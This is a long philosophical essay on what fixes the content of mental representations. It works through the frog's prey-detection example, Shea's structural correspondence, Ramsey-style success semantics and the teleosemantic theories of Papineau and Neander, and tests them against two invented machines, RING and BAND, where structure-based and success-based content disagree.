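# Disjunctive, plural or indeterminate content when structure and success disagree

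## What mental content is and two things that may fix it

Mental content is what a thought, perception or other internal state is about. A belief that today is Tuesday is about the day of the week, and a pattern of firing in a rat's brain can be about where the rat is in a room. Psychologists and neuroscientists routinely use such states to explain behaviour, but they have no agreed account of what gives a state its content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the content question and regards the lack of an answer as a gap in the foundations of sciences that otherwise work rather well.

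In practice, two researchers can agree on everything that causes a neural state and everything it goes on to cause, and still disagree about what it represents. Shea mentions the dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely keep track of what other people do. The researchers lack a theory for working out what a state represents from the established facts about the system.

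### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

The vehicle is the physical state or activity pattern that does the representing, such as ink on a page, a voltage in a computer, or a burst of activity in some neurons. The content is the condition in the world that the vehicle represents. The vehicle is correct if that condition holds and incorrect otherwise.

A mental state misrepresents when things are not as it represents them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers think that a state incapable of misrepresenting would not be a representation. In an example from an older version of the entry, someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is a neural state in the observer and its content is *cat*, but the object is a newspaper, so the state misrepresents it.

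A theory of content must leave room for mistakes of this kind. A state that nothing could make incorrect would rule nothing out, and so would not represent the world as being one way rather than another. Mistakes also help explain what people do. In one of Shea's examples, a man reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left because he misjudged the time by fifteen minutes. A theory that did not allow for error could not give such explanations.

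The most obvious theory, that a vehicle represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. Suppose cats usually cause a certain belief state in Joan, but one day a small fox causes it. Joan seems to be wrong about what is in front of her. But the fox is now among the causes, so the theory assigns her state the content *a cat or a small fox*, which makes the state true. The same would happen with anything else that caused it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

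Disjunctive content makes error impossible only when the disjunction includes every cause of the state. A state with the content "A or B" can still be wrong, because that content excludes everything else.

### The frog and its candidates

Much of the debate uses the frog as its example. A frog ignores a dead fly, but if the fly moves, the frog turns its body, snaps out its tongue, catches the fly and wipes its mouth. It can do this without practice as soon as it is no longer a tadpole. The Museum at Texas Tech University's *How Do Predators Detect Their Prey* attributes the skill to cells in the optic tectum, a visual part of the frog's brain, that are sensitive to size, shape, contrast and movement. None of these features is unique to flies, so other small, dark, moving things set off the same neural state, and the frog snaps at them too. Frogs still get enough food this way where most such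 things are insects.

A candidate content for the neural state is any content that the facts about structure, causes and success do not rule out. There are three main ones here. *Dark speck* (short for something small, dark and moving) matches what the frog's visual system responds to. *Food* matches what kept ancestral frogs alive. *Fly* lies between them and matches what the snap catches when all goes well. The philosopher Karen Neander argued for *dark speck*, David Papineau for *fly* and Ruth Millikan for *food*.

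The candidates agree about an ordinary meal and come apart elsewhere:

| What sets off the state | *Dark speck* | *Fly* | *Food* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A fly with no food value | correct | correct | incorrect |
| A small dark beetle, good to eat | correct | incorrect | correct |
| A bit of dirt blowing past | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| An experimenter's hand | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

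The last row describes something that really happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, will try to catch a hand, or even its own limbs. So *dark speck* also leaves some room for error, though far less in healthy frogs. The requirement that mistakes be possible rules out the crude causal theory but gives no way to choose among the three columns.

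*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines this predicament as the indeterminacy problem, which a theory has if it warrants several contents where science and common sense warrant only one. The definition assumes that there is a single content to find, which some philosophers deny. Shea's standard is looser, requiring only that contents be determinate enough for correct representation to explain success and incorrect representation to explain failure.

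### Structure

Causes alone do not determine content, so philosophers have looked for something to add. One proposal starts from maps. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, follow the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski in treating the map as the "golden standard" of representation by structure. People can steer by a map, consult it away from the terrain, and discover that it is wrong. All this seems possible because the map's layout mirrors the layout of the ground.

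A structural correspondence is a mapping from vehicles to things in the world under which a relation among the vehicles matches a relation among the things. Shea gives the exact condition. Let V be a relation among some vehicles and H a relation among some things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

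V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

The double arrow means "if and only if", so V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things they map to.

On Shea's map, two points 6.5 cm apart represent that Cardiff is 65 km east of Swansea, so 1 cm on the map corresponds to 10 km on the ground. Let f take each dot to its city, let V be "is within 7 cm of" and let H be "is within 70 km of". For the Cardiff and Swansea dots, both sides of the condition are true. London's dot is more than 20 cm from Cardiff's, and London is more than 200 km from Cardiff, so for that pair both sides are false. The condition requires that, for every pair of dots on the map, both sides are true or both are false. Two dots can map to the same city, since Shea allows two vehicles to map to the same thing.

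A vehicle's structure-based content is what it would represent if structural correspondence alone decided the matter. This idea has trouble accounting for error. Read strictly, the condition fails if the printer misplaces a single dot, because the relation between some pair of dots then doesn't match the relation between the places they are mapped to. Under that mapping and those relations, a misprinted map of Wales would have no correspondence with Wales at all, so it could not count as a wrong map of Wales. A defender has to let the correspondence hold approximately or find the standard of correctness outside the printed sheet.

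The deeper problem is that correspondences are far too easy to find. In logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary. Suppose x₁ to x₄ are four macaques in order of dominance, and H is the relation "outranks". Any four vehicles can be matched with the monkeys at random, for example v₁ with x₃, v₂ with x₁, v₃ with x₄, and v₄ with x₂. Define V as the relation that holds between two vehicles just when the first one's monkey outranks the second one's. V then consists of the six pairs (v₂, v₄), (v₂, v₁), (v₂, v₃), (v₄, v₁), (v₄, v₃) and (v₁, v₃). This definition guarantees that Shea's condition holds, and the same method works for all 24 one-to-one matchings of the four vehicles with the four monkeys. Shea observes that, in the same sense, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey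 of India had mapped anything.

The recipe also works in the opposite direction, which is worse for a theory of content. If vehicles stand in a genuine physical relation, such as distance on paper, then any collection with the same number of members, whether cities, pebbles or monkeys, has some set of pairs that matches that relation under some mapping. If correspondence were enough for representation, a map of Wales would represent all of these collections just as much as it represents Wales.

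Shea thinks it would be too strict to require both relations to be natural ones, of the kind that figure in science, and that excluding other relations would also need a justification. He keeps structure as part of what determines content, but adds that it must help explain how the system performs its task functions. These are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that selection, learning, survival or design explains.

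### Success

The other proposal is that a vehicle's content is fixed by what acting on it achieves. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) connects with his pragmatism. His account of the simplest beliefs relies entirely on how they guide action.

The idea comes from Ramsey's half of a printed symposium, Ramsey and Moore (1927), *Facts and Propositions*. A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and no longer eats it. Ramsey suggests that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous in the sense that its actions are useful if, and only if, they really are poisonous. More generally, any actions that are useful if, and only if, *p* might count as a belief that *p*. Ramsey offered this tentatively and went straight on to beliefs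 that people express in words, which he treated differently.

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes how J. T. Whyte extended the idea to every belief in 1990. On Whyte's view, called success semantics, a belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action fulfils the desire. A vehicle's success-based content is the content it gets if the condition for successful action fixes its content.

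The word "guarantees" has caused most of the difficulty. Actions usually depend on several beliefs at once, so the truth of one belief seldom guarantees success. Defenders reply that the same belief contributes to many actions, in combination with different beliefs each time, and that a theorist can work out its contribution much as one solves simultaneous equations.

A harder case is an action that fails even though all the agent's beliefs are true. Someone goes to the cupboard for cookies, rightly believing they are inside, and finds the door locked. Whyte answers that agents also believe nothing will get in their way. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If people need this extra belief in order to act at all, it does not guarantee success, because people often act on a mere chance. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and explains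 nothing. Nanay therefore limits the approach to the simple states that immediately precede action, but *Still Unsuccessful* argues that unforeseen obstacles defeat this version too.

A frog is a simpler case than a person at a cupboard, but there is no good reason to credit frogs with desires. Teleosemantics replaces desire with biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, sets out the theory as a schema with four terms. Some part of an animal, the consumer, responds to a vehicle R with behaviour B. The consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E.

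Papineau illustrates the theory with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees on hearing one call, look up on hearing another, and look down on hearing a third. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is nearby, so the call that prompts it represents an eagle. Papineau then supposes, without vouching for the biology, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. The call would still represent an eagle. Selection can favour a signal that is usually false, because a needless glance does little harm while missing an eagle may be fatal. The disjunction problem does not arise, because the theory does not define a call's content by what causes it.

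For the frog, R is the neural state and B is the snap. If E is catching flying insects, then C is the presence of a flying insect in the direction of the snap. This rules out *dark speck* as the content, since a frog gains nothing by catching dirt. But the schema determines C only once E is fixed, and a successful snap has a series of useful effects: the frog catches the fly, swallows it, digests it and eventually reproduces. If E is nourishment, C becomes *food*. Papineau takes E to be the catch because that is the specific function of the prey-catching system, the job it does that the stomach and gut do not.

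"Ensures" also brings back a version of the locked cupboard problem. A snap feeds a frog only if there is gravity and enough oxygen, but nobody thinks the neural state represents those conditions. Some interpreters of Millikan, whose theory faces the same objection, reply that R's content includes only conditions specific to R. Gravity is present whether or not the frog is in state R, so it isn't part of the content. This reply handles constant background conditions well, but it is less effective for occasional obstacles, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment.

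Adding structure to the frog's case would not settle whether its neural state represents flies or dark specks. Suppose neighbouring neural states go with neighbouring directions, so the states form a small map the frog uses to aim. A fly and the dark speck it presents to the frog lie in the same direction, so the map fits both equally well. In other systems, structure may favour one content while success favours another.

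The same question arises for artificial systems. In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, researchers or automated methods label parts of a model with short descriptions, such as "the number seven" for a pattern of activity in a language model. Taken literally, a label assigns a content to a vehicle, so there can be the same choice between candidate contents as there is for the frog's neural state.

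A theorist who will not let one factor overrule the others has three options. The first is that the vehicle has a disjunctive content, a single content of the form "A or B" that is correct when either part holds. The second, content pluralism, is that the vehicle has both contents at once, each with its own correctness condition, so the same state can be correct under one and incorrect under the other. The third is that the vehicle's content is indeterminate, so no fact makes one candidate the content rather than another.

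## How structure and success come to disagree

The three options are hard to compare in the frog's case because nobody can count how often its neural state is true under each candidate content. Two invented machines avoid this difficulty. RING adds numbers, and its success-based content entails its structure-based content. BAND signals that a number is in a certain range, and neither of its contents entails the other.

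### RING

RING is an imaginary machine with 100 internal states arranged in a circle, numbered 0 to 99. To add 60 and 70, it starts at state 60 and moves 70 steps clockwise. It passes state 99, continues from state 0, stops at state 30 and prints "30". This is addition modulo 100, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 100. Here the remainder is the last two digits of the sum, so 130 becomes 30. Researchers have measured circular number representations inside real language models.

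RING learned to add by training on 1,000 problems, each with two numbers from 0 to 99. In 900 of them the sum was below 100, and in the rest it was 100 or more. A checker rewarded RING only for printing the true sum. RING earned 900 rewards, and training kept the circle because of them.

The vehicle is state 30, when it occurs as the answer to a problem. Shea's condition for a structural correspondence deals with relations between two things, while addition relates three. The definition by the philosopher Robert Cummins that Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, quotes allows for relations among any number of things, so the idea carries over. Write a ⊕ b for the state that RING reaches by starting at state a and moving b steps. Let f map each state to the remainder with the same number. Then, for every pair of states,

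f(a ⊕ b) = f(a) + f(b) (modulo 100).

This holds for all 10,000 ordered pairs. If f instead maps the states to ordinary whole numbers, and ⊕ to ordinary addition, the match fails for the 4,950 pairs whose sum is above 99, almost half of the total. The circle therefore mirrors the addition of remainders, and the structure-based content of state 30 is "the sum leaves remainder 30".

RING acts on state 30 by printing "30", and this earns a reward if and only if the sum is 30. So the success-based content is "the sum is 30".

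For 10 + 20, the structure-based and success-based contents are both true. For 60 + 70, the sum is 130, which leaves remainder 30 but is not 30, so the structure-based content is true and the success-based content is false. In this second case, a disjunctive content would make the state correct, pluralism would make it correct under one content and incorrect under the other, and indeterminacy would leave it unsettled whether the state is correct.

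### What each content gains and gives up

Over the whole training set, the two contents compare as follows:

| Content of RING's answers | How often it is true | How often RING earns a reward when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-based: "the sum leaves remainder *n*" | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Success-based: "the sum is *n*" | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |

Each content gets a perfect score in one column and a score ten points lower in the other. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez finds the same pattern in an imaginary creature, Democritus. A mechanism in Democritus's brain switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and he then grabs it and eats it. Most orange round things in the area are peaches, which are good for him. When the mechanism is on, it might represent an orange round thing or a peach.

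For any property F that the mechanism might detect, Martínez draws up two tables. The indication profile gives the probability that the mechanism is on or off when F is present, and the same when F is absent. The fitness matrix gives the value to the creature of each of these four outcomes, which are a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Together they yield the mechanism's fitness contribution, its average value to the creature:

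P(F) × [P(on | F) × w(on | F) + P(off | F) × w(off | F)]
+ P(not F) × [P(on | not F) × w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) × w(off | not F)].

Here P(on | F) is the probability that the mechanism is on given that F is present, and w(on | F) is the value of that outcome.

Martínez shows that the total is the same whether F is "peach" or "orange round thing". Redescribing the mechanism only reclassifies some episodes. If Democritus grabs an orange ball, the episode is a false alarm for a peach detector and a hit for a detector of orange round things, but it does him the same good or harm under either description.

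The sum is simpler for RING because only its answers matter. Let a reward count as 1 and its absence as 0. The average reward is then the probability that the content is true times the average reward when it is true, plus the probability that it is false times the average reward when it is false. The structure-based content is never false, so the average is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. For the success-based content, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, which is also 0.9. Training kept the circle because it produced this average reward, which is the same whichever content a theorist assigns.

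Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, presents Martínez's point as a choice between maximising two quantities. What philosophers call low contents, such as *dark speck* for the frog, are close to what triggers a state and maximise the probability that the state is true when it occurs. High contents, such as *food*, are close to what makes the behaviour useful and maximise the expected benefit of a true state. In RING, the structure-based content is low and the success-based content is high.

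The 90% figures depend on the choice of training problems, not on the circle itself. If RING were given each of the 10,000 possible pairs once, the success-based content would be true only 50.5% of the time, while the structure-based content would still be true every time. A theorist who prefers the structure-based content could count this stability in its favour. But the rewards, which depend on the mix of problems, also help explain why the machine has a circle at all.

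Martínez thinks the choice can be settled by building a single content out of all the candidates and whatever keeps them together in the environment. The properties of being orange, round and nutritious keep occurring together around Democritus because peach trees produce more peaches, so the content is *peach*. It's hard to see what would correspond to the peach in RING, where a remainder of 30 usually goes with a sum of 30 only because whoever set the problems chose mostly small numbers.

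### BAND

BAND is a machine with a row of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99 from left to right. On each occasion it encounters one whole number from 0 to 99. One of its states consists of activity in cells 40 to 79, and whenever this state occurs, the machine presses a lever. It gets a reward for pressing the lever if the number is from 50 to 89, and nothing otherwise.

For the structure-based content, let V be "is to the left of" and H be "is less than". Only one pairing of the 100 cells with the numbers 0 to 99 satisfies Shea's condition. The leftmost cell must go with 0, the next with 1, and so on. The active stretch then corresponds to the numbers 40 to 79, so the structure-based content is "the number is from 40 to 79". The success-based content is "the number is from 50 to 89", because that is when pressing the lever brings a reward.

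| Number that BAND meets | Structure-based content | Success-based content |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | true | false |
| 50 to 79 | true | true |
| 80 to 89 | false | true |
| Any other | false | false |

In RING, the success-based content makes the same claim about the last two digits as the structure-based content and adds that no digits come before them, so it can be true only when the structure-based content is also true. In BAND, either content can be true without the other, since 45 makes only the structure-based content true and 85 only the success-based one.

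This difference affects the trade-off. In RING the structure-based content was bound to be true at least as often as the success-based content, because a weaker claim can never be less probable than a stronger one that entails it. BAND offers no such guarantee. How often each content is true depends on which numbers set off the state, and neither the row nor the payoff determines that. Suppose the numbers that set it off all come up equally often:

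| Numbers that set off the state | Structure-based content true | Pays when it is true | Success-based content true | Pays when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 79 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 40 to 89 | 80% | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| 50 to 89 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row repeats RING's pattern with a larger gap. In the middle row the structure-based content has lost its advantage, and in the bottom row it is true less often than its rival. A low content in Martínez's sense follows whatever triggers the state. In RING that coincides with the structure-based content, because state 30 occurs exactly when the sum leaves remainder 30, but in BAND the two may differ. So an argument that favours low contents because they are more often true does not, in general, support structure-based content.

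Bergman notes that a low condition only has to make the high one more likely than usual, as dark specks do for frog food, and need not follow from it logically. BAND's contents are connected in this looser way. If all the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, a number has a 40% chance of lying between 50 and 89, and a 75% chance if it lies between 40 and 79. But the two ranges are the same size, so the connection is equally strong in both directions and doesn't show which content is the low one.

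### Disagreement or plain error

A state can also be false because of a malfunction. Suppose a worn part makes RING answer 20 + 30 with state 51. The sum is 50, which neither equals 51 nor leaves remainder 51, so both contents are false. This is an ordinary error that a new part would fix. But no repair would change RING's answer to 60 + 70, because a circle that is working properly also stops at state 30.

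In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) describes mistakes more generally by separating a representation's content, which is what it depicts, from its target, which is what the system is using it to depict on that occasion. In his main example, a chess program's target is the position that a certain series of moves would produce. The program instead represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a move because it seems to lead to a draw. The representation depicts the stalemate correctly, but the program makes an error by applying it to a position that isn't a stalemate.

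According to Cummins, a representation's target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces the representation. The representation's content has to depend on something else, because if either determined the other, they would always match and there would be no error. A representation can therefore be true and still be a mistake. Cummins imagines a student who learns that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same is true of letters in pronounceable non-words. The student remembers only the statement about words. When an exam asks which statement best describes the effect, the student chooses that one and gets the question wrong, although the statement is true.

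Ordinary programming errors can have the same form. Johnson describes writing a program that was meant to average five grades but kept prompting for a sixth. The program correctly stored 5 as the size of its list, but it also used that number as the stopping point for a count that began at 0, which was wrong because counting from 0 through 5 takes in six grades.

RING's answer to 60 + 70 looks like another case in which one content misses its target, rather than a conflict between two contents, but Cummins's definition does not count it as an error. The state depicts a remainder of 30, and RING uses it for the sum, which is 130. Cummins counts a use of a representation as an error when the target fails to satisfy the content, and 130 does leave remainder 30. By that test, RING makes no errors in training. A stricter test would require the state to depict exactly the sum, just as the exam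 required exactly the right statement. State 30 would then be an error when the sum is 130, but also when the sum is 30, because it depicts only a remainder. All 1,000 answers would be errors. Neither test singles out the 100 answers that the checker marks as errors.

Cummins's next chapter, *More about Error*, introduces forced error, which seems to fit RING better. A forced error occurs when a system has to represent something but has no suitable representation for it. The Fahrenheit scale, for instance, cannot represent ratios of temperature. RING has no state for 130, so its answer to 60 + 70 might be a forced error, as might the other 99 answers that earn no reward. But these are forced errors only if the 100 states depict the ordinary numbers 0 to 99, which is the success-based reading. If the states depict remainders, RING has a state for every remainder. So Cummins's distinction can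 describe the disagreement in RING, but it cannot settle it without first assuming one of the two contents.

BAND is easier for Cummins. Suppose the target is the number the machine has just encountered, and the row fixes the content as 40 to 79. When the number is 45, the state is correct, but pressing the lever brings no reward. When it is 85, the state is incorrect, but pressing is rewarded. Cummins accepts both combinations because he distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its effectiveness. A field mouse may do better with a quick system that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slower one that makes fewer errors. Cummins doesn't define accuracy as effectiveness because then we couldn't say that the drawbacks of accuracy sometimes outweigh its benefits.

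Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, finds this position odd. On Cummins's account, content in use depends on what the system is trying to represent, not on how the system then uses the result. A representation could count as correct even if the system broke down when trying to use it. Millikan thinks the mechanism's job is to produce something the rest of the system can use, and that this use determines how to read it. On her view, BAND's state should be incorrect when the number is 45, because the lever cannot do its job.

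Part of the dispute is verbal, as Millikan points out. She uses "content of a representation" for roughly what Cummins calls the content of an application (a representation together with its target). But they would still disagree about BAND even if they used the same vocabulary. Applying the state to the current number has the content "this number is from 40 to 79" on Cummins's account, but would have the content "this number is from 50 to 89" on Millikan's.

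*Representation and unexploited content* argues that a representation can have content that its system cannot yet exploit, and that teleosemantics cannot account for this. Suppose an engineer adds a part to RING that detects when the machine passes state 99 and prints a "1" in front of the answer. RING now prints "130" for 60 + 70 and earns all 1,000 rewards, although the circle has not changed. The structural theorist can say that state 30 represented the last two digits all along and that the new part lets the machine use this content. On a success-based theory, the content of state 30 changed when the engineer installed the part, since printing "30" after the "1" now succeeds when the last two digits are 30. This is awkward because the state arises in the same way as before, though a defender can reply that its function has changed.

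### Does structure make content more determinate?

Some defenders of structure-based theories claim that structure makes content more determinate than detection does. A detector is a state that a certain kind of stimulus sets off, such as the frog's neural state or the mechanism in Democritus's brain. If the claim were right, it would be a reason to trust the structure-based content when structure and success disagree. *Structural representations* argues that structural similarity is a "fuel of success" for the systems that use it, and that representations that work this way differ from detectors. But the commentary *How mind might matter* notes that the philosopher O'Brien, who defends a theory of this sort, treats indeterminacy as a problem the theory still has to solve.

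The most direct reply is that there are not two kinds of representation to compare. Artiga reports in *Understanding Structural Representations* that several critics, including Nirshberg and Shapiro, argue that detectors already are structural representations. In Artiga's example, a cell in a cricket's ear is "on" when there is ultrasound from hunting bats and "off" when there is not. The cell fires 50 times faster when it is on, and ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than the background noise. If "on" is mapped to ultrasound and "off" to noise, the relation between the two firing rates matches the relation between the two sounds. The cricket escapes from bats because of this match. If that is enough for structural representation, then having a structure cannot give a state any determinacy that detectors lack.

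Artiga thinks the two sides are probably talking about different things. A system can use each of its states because the states line up with the right things in the world. The cricket does only this, and on this reading the critics are right. But a system can also use the relations among its states, as someone does when they measure the distance between two dots on a map to find out how far apart two cities are. The cricket does not use the fact that one firing rate is 50 times the other. RING does use such relations, since it finds its answers by moving around the circle.

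So RING is a fairer test of whether structure makes content determinate, if we consider only the circle and its way of adding and ignore the numerals that people type in and read off. The mapping that pairs state 30 with remainder 30 preserves addition, but other mappings do too. One of them multiplies every state's number by 3 and keeps the last two digits, which pairs state 60 with 80, state 70 with 10 and state 30 with 90. States 60 and 70 add to state 30, and 80 + 10 = 90, so the sum still comes out right, as it does for every other pair. Any multiplier below 100 that shares no factor with 100 except 1 also preserves addition. There are 40 of these, counting 1, and they pair state 30 with 10, 30, 70 or 90.

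This result partly supports both sides. If the states were 100 unrelated detectors and the only requirement were to pair each with a different remainder, state 30 could go with any of the 100 remainders. The circle cuts the candidates to four. It also makes them easy to tell apart, because once state 1 is paired with remainder 1, every other pairing follows. RING reaches state 2 by adding 1 and 1, state 3 by adding 1 and 2, and so on. If the detectors were unrelated, a separate fact would have to settle what each one represents.

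But structure does not provide the first pairing, which in RING comes from how the machine turns typed numerals into states and states into printed numerals. Millikan makes the general point against Cummins. An isomorphism, or one-to-one structural correspondence, relates two structures only after someone has specified which objects and relations belong to each, and often a few initial pairings as well. By her account, Cummins holds that a representation equally depicts everything isomorphic to it. She objects that, under a suitable reading, the chess program's representation could stand for any position, so something has to fix the reading before anyone can call the representation correct. Her own candidate is how the system evolved or learned to use the representation. Detectors can get the same kind of help, so structure's advantage is only that it needs less of it.

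Fixing the first pairing does not remove RING's conflict. It rules out the reading on which state 30 represents a remainder of 90, but leaves open whether the state represents "the sum leaves remainder 30" or "the sum is 30".

BAND's conflict is more fragile. If cells further to the left matched greater numbers rather than smaller ones, the active stretch would correspond to 20 to 59. If the row instead covered the numbers 10 to 109, with the leftmost cell paired with 10, the stretch would correspond to 50 to 89, the range in which pressing the lever is rewarded. The disagreement would then disappear without any change to the cells or the rewards. BAND's structure and success disagree only because the machine never encounters a number outside the range 0 to 99, which is a fact about its surroundings rather than about the row.

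## Letting one factor decide: Papineau and Neander

A theorist who has to choose between two candidate contents can use one kind of fact to decide. Papineau and Neander both use facts about function, but Papineau holds that a state's content depends on the function of the part of the animal that uses the state, while Neander holds that it depends on the function of the part that produces it. Papineau took his central idea from one of Neander's papers, yet the two theories give different answers about the frog and about RING.

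### Papineau and the part that uses the state

Neander's 1995 paper, *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning*, shows why a theory based on success has to specify which kind of success counts. Bergman quotes its example of a male hoverfly that chases females. Such chases helped his ancestors pass on their genes only if the female was fertile, lived long enough to lay her eggs, and had fertile young. If the male's visual state represents everything that reproductive success requires, he misrepresents the world whenever he chases an infertile female or one that a bat is about to eat. Neander raised this objection against Millikan, but it threatens any theory that ties content to the benefits of acting on a state.

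Papineau responds by counting only a component's specific function, an idea he takes from Neander's paper. To find this function, we divide the animal into parts in stages. The body divides into the brain, the temperature-regulating system, the cardiovascular system and so on. The cardiovascular system then divides into the heart, the lungs and the blood vessels. At this stage the heart is still undivided, and its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, which is to pump blood.

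Pumping also helps to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive, and selection favoured hearts for those effects too. But the heart shares those functions with other organs. If oxygen fails to circulate, the lungs may be at fault while the heart does its job. So on Papineau's test, an effect isn't specific to a component if it can fail to occur while the component is doing its job.

The frog's prey-catching system turns the head and snaps the tongue. It uses a separate channel of visual information from those that steer the frog round obstacles and away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without the others. If the frog catches a fly but cannot swallow or digest it, the fault lies outside the prey-catching system, so Papineau takes that system's specific function to be catching flying insects and the content of the neural state to be *fly*.

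This answer assumes that the state belongs to the prey-catching system. But the state also leads to swallowing and digestion, so one could treat it as part of a larger prey-digesting system, and its content would then be *food*. Papineau once thought that this left the content open. He now answers by dividing the larger system, as he does the body, into parts, which catch, swallow and digest prey. This division need not mention the neural state, because the larger system works as long as its parts do, however they do it. The state appears only when one divides the catching part further.

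Bergman doubts that the test yields the content Papineau wants. Suppose the frog catches a poisonous fly. The frog has no other system whose job is to make sure that its insects are safe, so the failure can't be blamed on another component. It is then unclear why the specific function should be to catch flying insects rather than to catch non-poisonous ones. If the function is to catch non-poisonous ones, the neural state represents a non-poisonous flying insect.

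Papineau might reply that poison does its harm only after the prey-catching system has finished its work. But mud also fails to feed the frog only after the catch. Papineau counts catching mud as a failure because the frog gains nothing from it, and the frog gains nothing from catching a poisonous fly either. His reason for excluding the content *dark speck* therefore also seems to require that the content include *non-poisonous*.

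*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* finds a similar gap in Millikan's theory, which also focuses on what uses a state. In its example, a dragonfly's neurons respond to small moving targets and steer it to its prey with a 95% success rate. The motor system that uses these neurons needs a mosquito to be there, not a pattern of light on the retina, so the theory can exclude the light as a content. But ancestral dragonflies survived partly because mosquitoes were nutritious, small enough and free of poison, and the motor system's needs do not single out one of these properties.

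Shea could reply that causal explanations do not usually mention every relevant detail, and are even less likely to list everything that could have gone wrong but didn't. Someone explaining why frogs have the snap would mention flies and leave out poison. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* accepts that this reply excludes some contents but doubts that it excludes most of the troublesome ones. The reply also works better where poisonous flies are rare. If a third of the flies around a pond were poisonous, an explanation of the frogs' success that left out poison would be missing something important.

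Beliefs can also have benefits that don't depend on their truth. Papineau's earlier chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* discusses people who are about to fight and believe that they won't get hurt. Natural selection may have favoured this belief because it stops people flinching, even when it is false. If every benefit helped to fix content, the belief could count as true of people who were about to be injured. Papineau therefore distinguishes the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires, from special purposes such as preventing a flinch. A coward whose strongest desire is to stay unhurt will satisfy it only if the belief is true. This distinction works well for people, but it relies on desires, which Papineau does not think frogs have. A frog's content must therefore be fixed by the idea of a specific function alone.

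### Neander and the part that produces the state

In *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander (2017) combines teleosemantics with causal theories of reference and state-space semantics. The book covers sensory and perceptual states and leaves the concepts in thoughts and beliefs to other theories. Martínez quotes its basic rule in a review of the book. Let R be a state that a sensory system S produces. R represents C if and only if S has the function of producing R in response to C, because of C itself rather than something that merely accompanies it.

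Neander calls a function of this kind a response function. The idea needs some defence, because functions are normally effects, and being caused by something is not an effect. Neander answers that a system can have the function of doing one thing in response to another. For example, melatonin makes animals sleepy, and many animals do better if they produce it when the light fades than at dawn or at random, so selection can favour the response to fading light. Martínez points out that Millikan had already described functions like this, such as the chameleon's function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. Both sides accept that response functions exist, but they disagree about whether these functions fix content.

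For the frog, the rule gives the content *dark speck*. According to Neander and Peter Schulte's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frog's visual system has never been sensitive to whether dark specks are nutritious, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Selection favoured the response because dark specks were often food, but being food is not part of the content. The same reasoning excludes *non-poisonous*, so Neander avoids the objection that Bergman raises against Papineau.

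Neander also appeals to mainstream theories of vision, which hold that the visual system represents an object's visible surface features before it represents any hidden properties. If the frog's state meant *food*, the frog would represent a hidden property without having represented the visible ones. In the book Neander develops this argument with research on toads, especially on T5-2 cells in the optic tectum. She argues that explaining how a toad processes visual information requires contents such as shape and movement, and that the content *toad food* serves other purposes, such as making sense of the animal in everyday terms.

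#### Mistakes without malfunctions

The 1995 paper has a further argument for *dark speck*, which Bergman summarises. If the frog's state means *fly* or *food*, the frog is wrong every time it snaps at a speck of mud. But its visual system is working as it evolved to work, so it seems strange to call the response an error. Neander accepts that healthy people often make mistakes, but she thinks this is because people learn and draw inferences, and a good method of inference can still lead to a false conclusion. A frog, by contrast, is presumably born with its response to dark specks.

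Papineau says this argument rests on a mistaken assumption, that a trait in a healthy animal cannot fail just because its surroundings are unhelpful. Sperm are a counterexample, although Papineau uses them to make a different point. Their function is to fertilise an egg, and nearly all of them die without doing so, though most have nothing wrong with them. Shea similarly argues that when a function involves the outside world, an animal can fail to perform it without any internal fault.

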